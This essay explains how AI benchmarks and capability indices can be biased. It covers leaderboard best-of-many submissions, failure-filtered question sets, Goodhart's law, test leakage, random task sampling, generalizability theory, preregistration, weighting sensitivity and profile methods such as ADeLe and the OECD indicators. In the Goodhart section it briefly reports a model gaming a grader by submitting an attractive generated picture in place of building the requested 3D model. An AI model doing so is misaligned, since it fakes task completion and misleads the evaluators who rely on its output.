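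The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company submits N identical copies and publishes the highest score, the expected gain is that standard error times the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Identical copies | Average maximum | Expected gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
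| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

Meta's versions presumably weren't identical, so choosing among them could have raised its score more. Part of that gain would have been genuine, because Meta would sometimes have picked a better model. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't say how much Meta gained. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard, but readers don't need to trust their motives to accept the experiment with identical copies.

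Publishing the best of several settings is a milder version of the same practice. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. This made little difference on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, where Astra's six scores averaged 98.3% and the best was 99.9%.

### Questions that models have failed

Task selection can also lower AI scores. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models had answered wrongly, because its organisers wanted very hard ones. Scores on such a test start low, however well the models could do on the rejected questions.

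Suppose a model answers 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly, and the tester makes a new test from the 100 it got wrong. The model scores 0% on the new test. A slightly better model answers 930 of the original questions correctly, including 50 of those 100, so it scores 50% on the new test. A gain of 3 percentage points on the original test becomes a gain of 50 on the new one.

Some of the apparent progress may not require a better model. If 40 of the 100 failures were on questions the first model gets right half the time, it will answer about 20 of them correctly on a second attempt, and its score will rise from 0% to 20% without any change to the model.

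When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best models scored below 10%. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools, according to OpenAI's table. Models have become much better at hard academic questions, but the low starting point exaggerates how fast they improved across all such questions.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied a similar filter to easy questions. They began with model failures that people shared on social media, then wrote new questions about skills such as counting objects and following arrows. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple, need no expertise, and make a failure seem absurd.

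Four people then tried each of the 315 remaining questions, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least three people got right. Further checks left 136 questions. Each has three variants that test the same skill, such as the same puzzle with different names, which makes 544 questions in 136 families.

Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models six attempts at each question. The five leading models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. The stricter measure is the chance of being right 16 times out of 16, with four attempts at each question in a family. If a model is right c times out of six on a question, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, are all correct is

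C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. For c = 5, this is 5/15, or one-third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family is therefore right 96% of the time but scores only 33% for consistency.

On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on consistency. Consistency matters to a business that wants to leave a system unsupervised, but few businesses need 16 correct answers in a row to the kind of question in this test.

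People were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, which is less than the leading models managed on a single attempt. Removing the questions that people found hardest had raised that figure from 80.3%. All four people were right on only 86 of the final 136 questions, or 63%. Nobody tested whether one person would be right 16 times out of 16, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

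The test also can't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues discarded questions that all five models in the original group answered correctly every time. The test is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes models make. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, made up 73% of the wrong answers.

Different questions were also hard for people and for models. Models did best on mathematics and following step-by-step rules, and worst on vision, while people showed the reverse. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A tester could therefore favour machines by making a test mostly logical deduction, or favour people by making it mostly object counting, and describe every question as easy in both cases.

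Reasoning effort could also change which model ranked higher. At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra was more consistent than Gemini 4 Neon (92.4% versus 85.8%). At low effort, Astra's score fell by at least 18 points and Neon's hardly changed, which put Neon ahead.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For AI, the problem is that a score depends both on general ability and on skills that help only with that test:

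score = general ability + test-specific skill

As long as nobody trains for the test, models probably have similar amounts of test-specific skill, and the score is a fair guide to ability. But suppose a month of work could add 2 points to a model's score by improving its general ability, or 10 points by improving its test-specific skill. A company that wants the highest score will choose the 10 points. If a rival started with an equal model and spent the month on general ability, the rival will score lower even though it now has the better model.

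Singh and colleagues measured this effect by training three versions of a model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. Companies with many models on the Arena receive more of this data, so private testing can also help them by giving them more to train on.

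Old questions can also leak into training data. OpenAI was concerned about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the lower scores don't prove that either model had learned the old answers. But the original scores were a poor guide to how the models would do on new flaws.

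Training for a test is less of a problem when the test is a large and varied sample of a job, because practising for it is then much the same as learning the job. Goodhart's law matters most when the test is narrow, or when something easier to produce than good work can earn a high score, as when GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive generated picture instead of building a 3D model.

### Filters in tests of paid work

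Economic measures have the same faults, although their tasks come from real jobs. The people who build these measures usually keep work that is digital, easy to grade or highly paid, and a system may be unusually good or bad at such work. In an invented economy with 100 hours of work, a system can do the following.

| Kind of work | Hours | Share the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and easy to grade | 30 | 75% |
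| Digital and hard to grade | 30 | 35% |
| Physical | 40 | 5% |

The system can do 35% of all the work. If the tester leaves out physical work, as GDPval mostly does, the score rises to 55%. If the tester also leaves out work that is hard to grade, the score rises to 75%. If the tester then keeps only the tasks that the system failed, the score drops to zero. The Remote Labor Index applied a mild form of this last step when it excluded content writing.

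Selecting only highly paid work can raise or lower a language model's score. It tends to favour the models by replacing care work and cleaning with law and finance, where more of the work is done on a computer. But it can also bring in longer and harder projects, and on GDPval the models did worse as tasks got longer.

Even among tests of office work, the choice of test can change whether a new model ranks above the old one. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, but about 45 points lower on the company's version of GDPval. On the usual scale for such scores, Astra's work would win about 63% of direct comparisons with Sol's on the first test and about 44% on the second. Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, which may partly explain its lower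 score on that test.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version of the index, which gives AA-Briefcase 15% of the weight and leaves out GDPval. Whatever the reason, this removes a test on which Astra did worse than its predecessor.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of tasks. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of business software, Astra scored 68.5% when Artificial Analysis gave partial credit, but it completed every part of the task on 41.6% of attempts.

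These choices have also changed what the Intelligence Index measures. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 replaced some established tests with paid work, and in June 2026 Artificial Analysis shifted version 4.1 further towards tasks that take models many steps. The index still includes academic questions and still has "intelligence" in its name, but the move towards paid work may explain part of any change in a model's rank between versions.

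## How can a battery be chosen with less bias?

A tester who sees the results before finalising the tasks can unintentionally favour one system. The simplest protection is to define the full set of eligible tasks first and then draw from it at random. In a simple random sample, every task has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the tester divides the set into groups, such as occupations, and draws tasks at random from each group, so that none is left out by chance.

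### Brunswik's representative design

In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues sampled people carefully but hardly thought about how they sampled the situations they put people in. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe his alternative, representative design, in which the experimenter draws situations at random from the environment the results are supposed to apply to. For a 1944 study of how well people judge size, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments, and asked how big the object in front of her was. This gave 180 situations that neither of them had picked for being easy or hard.

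Later research found that much of people's apparent overconfidence came from how researchers chose their questions. Psychologists would ask people which of two cities was larger, for example, and how sure they were. People were usually too sure, and many researchers took this as a basic flaw in human reasoning. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues suspected that researchers had picked too many trick questions. When they drew pairs of German cities at random, people were right 71.7% of the time and their average confidence was 70.8%. On questions selected in the usual way, people were right 52.9% of the time, with average confidence of 66.7%. A later review of 130 sets of results found the same pattern, even after allowing for how hard the questions were.

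Random sampling is a lot of work, and even Brunswik's followers rarely do it. Dhami and colleagues examined 74 studies in his tradition, and only 12 reported sampling real cases at random. Brunswik accepted that an experimenter might have to settle for covering the main types of situation, but he considered such coverage primitive.

A tester may also find that most of the universe of tasks is impossible to test. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) wanted to avoid hand-picking tasks, so they started with all 2,058 core tasks that O*NET lists for 123 occupations in business, management and computing. Only 149 of these (7%) could be tested with a practical exam that a language model could take using only text and no tools. The leading models had median scores of 65% to 79% on the exams.

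A model that can do 70% of those 149 tasks might be able to do as few as 5% of the original 2,058 or as many as 98%, depending on how it would do on the untested tasks. The selection rule is still better than hand-picking, because anyone can see what it left out. But a tester who uses such a rule should report, next to the score, that the test covered only 7% of the original tasks.

### How many tasks are enough?

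Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed, treats a person's score as a sample from all the scores they could have got with other tasks, graders or occasions. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each of these sources. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied the theory to schoolchildren doing practical science and mathematics and to military personnel doing parts of their jobs. Navy machinists, for instance, read gauges and operated equipment in a ship's engine room while two examiners watched.

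The examiners agreed closely, so adding more of them would have made little difference. The main source of error was that people who did well on one task often did badly on another. If σ²ₚ is the variance of people's true average performance and σ²ₑ is the variance that comes from this unevenness and other error on a single task, the reliability of a score from n tasks is

reliability = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₑ/n)

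A reliability of 0.80 means that 80% of the variance in scores reflects differences that would persist with other tasks from the same universe. For the machinists, the reliability with one task was 0.19, so σ²ₑ was about 4.3 times σ²ₚ. With 17 tasks, the reliability rises to 1 / (1 + 4.3/17), or 0.80.

| People tested | Reliability with one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science investigations | 0.15 | 23 |
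| Pupils, mathematics | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, California science test | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 0.12 | 35 |

A tester could use fewer tasks by making them all alike, but Shavelson and colleagues warn that the tasks might then represent the subject less well. Their finding about examiners may not apply to AI benchmarks, because the military examiners marked each step of a task right or wrong, whereas GDPval's graders compare whole pieces of work and disagree quite often.

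The same reasoning gives a margin of error for GDPval's gold subset, which has 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. Suppose a system succeeds on half of them. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of its score would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 220) ≈ 3.4 points

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent tasks, as *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) explains, so halving it would take 880 tasks. But a system that can do one accounting task is more likely to be able to do another. If results on tasks from the same occupation correlate at 0.3, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, and the standard error becomes

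3.4 × √2.2 ≈ 5.0 points

The 220 tasks are then worth only 100 independent ones. The table shows what the tester would gain by choosing them differently.

| Occupations | Tasks in each | Total tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 5 | 220 | 5.0 |
| 44 | 10 | 440 | 4.6 |
| 88 | 5 | 440 | 3.5 |
| 220 | 1 | 220 | 3.4 |

Spreading 220 tasks over 220 occupations reduces the error more than doubling the number of tasks in the same 44.

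These figures treat the occupations as a random sample from a longer list. If the tester only wants to know about those 44, the choice of occupations adds no random error, and the standard error falls to 3.4 × √0.7, or about 2.8 points. OpenAI chose the 44 for their total wages and digital work, not at random, so neither standard error measures how far off the score might be for the occupations it left out.

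Questions within a benchmark can overlap as well. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that some questions stayed correlated even after accounting for the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. A benchmark with thousands of questions can therefore be less precise than its size suggests.

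### More tasks or more benchmarks?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used generalizability theory to find out what would make rankings of AI agents more trustworthy. They analysed about 30,000 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. A simplified version of their formula is

reliability = M / (M + B/b + H/h + T/N)

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. B, H and T measure how much a model's advantage changes from one benchmark, harness or task to another. The test uses b benchmarks, h harnesses and N tasks in all.

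For example, let M = 1, B = 1, H = 0.2 and T = 20. A test with 200 tasks from one benchmark and one harness has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.43. Even an unlimited number of tasks from that benchmark would raise it only to 0.45, because they would all share the benchmark's peculiarities. Spreading the 200 tasks over nine benchmarks instead raises the reliability to 0.71.

The real estimates are similar. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Adding tasks to a single benchmark without adding harnesses would have raised its reliability by at most about 0.10.

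The reliability of a ranking also depended on whether it compared complete systems, meaning models with particular harnesses, or models alone. It was at least 0.94 on every benchmark for complete systems, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. A company that will use a model in the same harness can therefore trust a ranking that would be a poor guide to which model is better in general. The estimates for models alone are uncertain because most of the nine benchmarks in the main dataset had only two harnesses.

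A reliable ranking can still be unfair. If all nine benchmarks favour programming, the order will probably stay the same no matter how many similar benchmarks are added.

### Who should choose the tasks?

The people who choose the tasks should preferably have no stake in who wins. Where that isn't possible, they can at least commit to the tasks and weights before anyone runs the test. The best-known evidence that this matters comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease in 2015. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did. Registration stopped researchers from picking the most flattering outcome after seeing the results, though it may not explain the whole drop,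 because treatments and trials changed in other ways too.

An AI company could commit in the same way by publishing its task list and weights before testing. If the tasks have to stay secret, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The company could still commit to a biased battery. It could also register ten batteries and publicise only one, so the register should include every planned test and its result. The tester also needs a rule for replacing tests that become too easy. Artificial Analysis had good reasons to drop GPQA Diamond, but with a rule such as "replace any test on which the top five models score over 90%", it would not have had to decide just after a major release.

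Keeping tasks secret protects against a different problem, developers training on them. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while several leading ones did about equally well on both. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find bad questions, so the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues propose seems necessary for trusting a secret test.

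Another option is for rivals to nominate the tasks. Suppose system A is 5 points better than system B on average, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each company tries both systems on 200 tasks and nominates the ten that most favour its own. A leads by about 25 points on the tasks its company nominated and trails by about 15 on the others. Over all 20 tasks, A leads by about 5 points, which matches its true average lead even though both companies chose selfishly.

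The method works less well if one developer can try more tasks than the other. If B's developer can try only 40 tasks, its nominations favour B less, and A's overall lead grows to about 9 points. The result is also useful only for comparing the two systems. Developers will rarely nominate tasks that both systems do badly, so the scores don't show how close either system is to human ability.

Scientists have tried a similar approach to testing rival theories. In a 2025 *Nature* study, supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed in advance on the experiments and on what each theory predicted. A group committed to neither theory ran the experiments on 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. The two camps still argued about what the results meant, but neither could complain that its opponents had chosen the experiments.

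### Which weights would change the winner?

Even if a tester chooses the weights carefully, someone else may reasonably prefer others, so the tester can report which weights would change the result. If one system is at least as good as another in every domain, no weighting can reverse their order. *A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-5 at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain. When each system is better in some domain, the result depends on the weights, as in this invented example.

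| Domain | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| Knowledge | 64 | 60 | 4 |
| Vision | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Equal weights | 62 | 60 | 2 |

B can win only if vision has more than 29% of the weight, and it always wins if vision has more than 55%. Between those figures, the winner depends on how the tester divides the remaining weight between reasoning and knowledge. If people agree that every domain should have between 20% and 40% of the weight, A never scores below B. Reporting these ranges takes only a sentence or two and is much more informative than reporting that "A wins by two points".

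The share of possible weightings that each system wins depends on how the tester divides up the abilities. If every combination of weights is equally likely, A wins 68% of the time. If the tester splits vision into pictures and video, and B leads by 10 points on both, A's share drops to 41%. Treating all weightings equally is therefore no more neutral than treating all possible problems equally. It is better to use ranges of weights that people can defend, and a tester should ask for these ranges before showing anyone the scores.

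### Rating what each task demands

A tester can avoid choosing how to average the domains by reporting a profile, which gives a separate score for each one. But percentage scores still depend on how hard each domain's questions are. A system might score 80% in reasoning and 50% in knowledge only because the reasoning questions were easier.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rating the questions first. Its method, ADeLe, gives each question a level on each of 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a task is. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be rated 4 for understanding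 other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated with the agreed ratings of five people at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that aren't more demanding on any other scale. On the scale for natural science, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of such questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If a tester added 500 copies of every level-5 question to make the model look worse, its score would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. Ability levels therefore resist one common form of cherry-picking, changing the mix of easy and hard questions.

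The ratings also show what existing benchmarks test. A civil service exam that is supposed to measure logical reasoning is also considerably demanding on most of the other scales, so a low score might not be due to poor logic. The questions in TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, are so similar in difficulty that the test can't distinguish moderate from great ability. Very few of the 20 benchmarks require much understanding of other people.

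Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They tested the program on 15 models and measured its success by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Questions to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
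| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

The last row matters most to someone who wants to use a model for something nobody has tested. The program still puts about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order, so it isn't reliable enough for an important decision. But a model's average score would do no better than guessing, because it gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly. A language model trained on the text of the questions matched ADeLe's 0.84 on familiar tasks but did much worse on new benchmarks.

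ADeLe covers only text, and the best model in the study, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so current models would need harder questions. People also had to choose the 18 scales, which leave out qualities that some people consider part of intelligence, such as patience and originality, however accurate the ratings are.

### The OECD's indicators

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has built a profile that also includes robots. Its AI Capability Indicators took five years to develop, and the OECD says 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The indicators have nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can match every aspect of the human ability.

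The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as of November 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and the combined category of knowledge, learning and memory. It rates AI at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. To reach a level, a system had to reliably show most of the abilities described for that level. The language models of the time only just reached level 3 for language, because they made things up and reasoned poorly.

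These ratings date from 2024 and predate all the leading models of 2026. The OECD explains that every rating was a 2 or a 3 partly because its experts put past achievements at the bottom of the scales and unsolved problems at the top. A middle rating therefore doesn't mean that AI was halfway to human ability. The experts also placed the same problem at different levels on different scales. AI stops inventing facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but it can critically evaluate its own knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale.

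The ratings also describe the best system in each field, which is not the same system across fields. AlphaZero, which plays board games, is the example of level 3 creativity, while language models were typically at level 2. High ratings across fields would therefore not show that any one system was general, just as Nilsson's thousand separate programs would not.

The ratings still depend heavily on expert judgement because, as the OECD accepts, good benchmarks for the higher levels are often missing. The indicators are useful mainly as a list of what to test, including social skills and handling objects, which benchmark builders tend to neglect. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD has also matched the nine scales to the requirements of different occupations. Researchers can use this to examine which missing abilities keep AI out of a particular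 job, though any errors in the ratings would carry over into their results.

### Which universe?

Random sampling removes a tester's favouritism within a universe, but somebody still has to choose the universe. Brunswik conceded that he had never precisely defined the universe in his 1944 study. Its situations came from one student's daily life, and a farmer would have looked at different objects.

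In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) describes an investigator, Smith, who needs people to mark answers. Smith might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a marker, while another investigator might want only high school teachers. Smith's choice may be of little use to the other investigator, but that doesn't make it wrong. Likewise, a labour ministry that wants to know how much work AI could take over should sample from all paid work, including routine work, and perhaps from unpaid work too. A researcher who wants to know how a system copes with unfamiliar problems should leave out most of those tasks, because the system has seen thousands like them.
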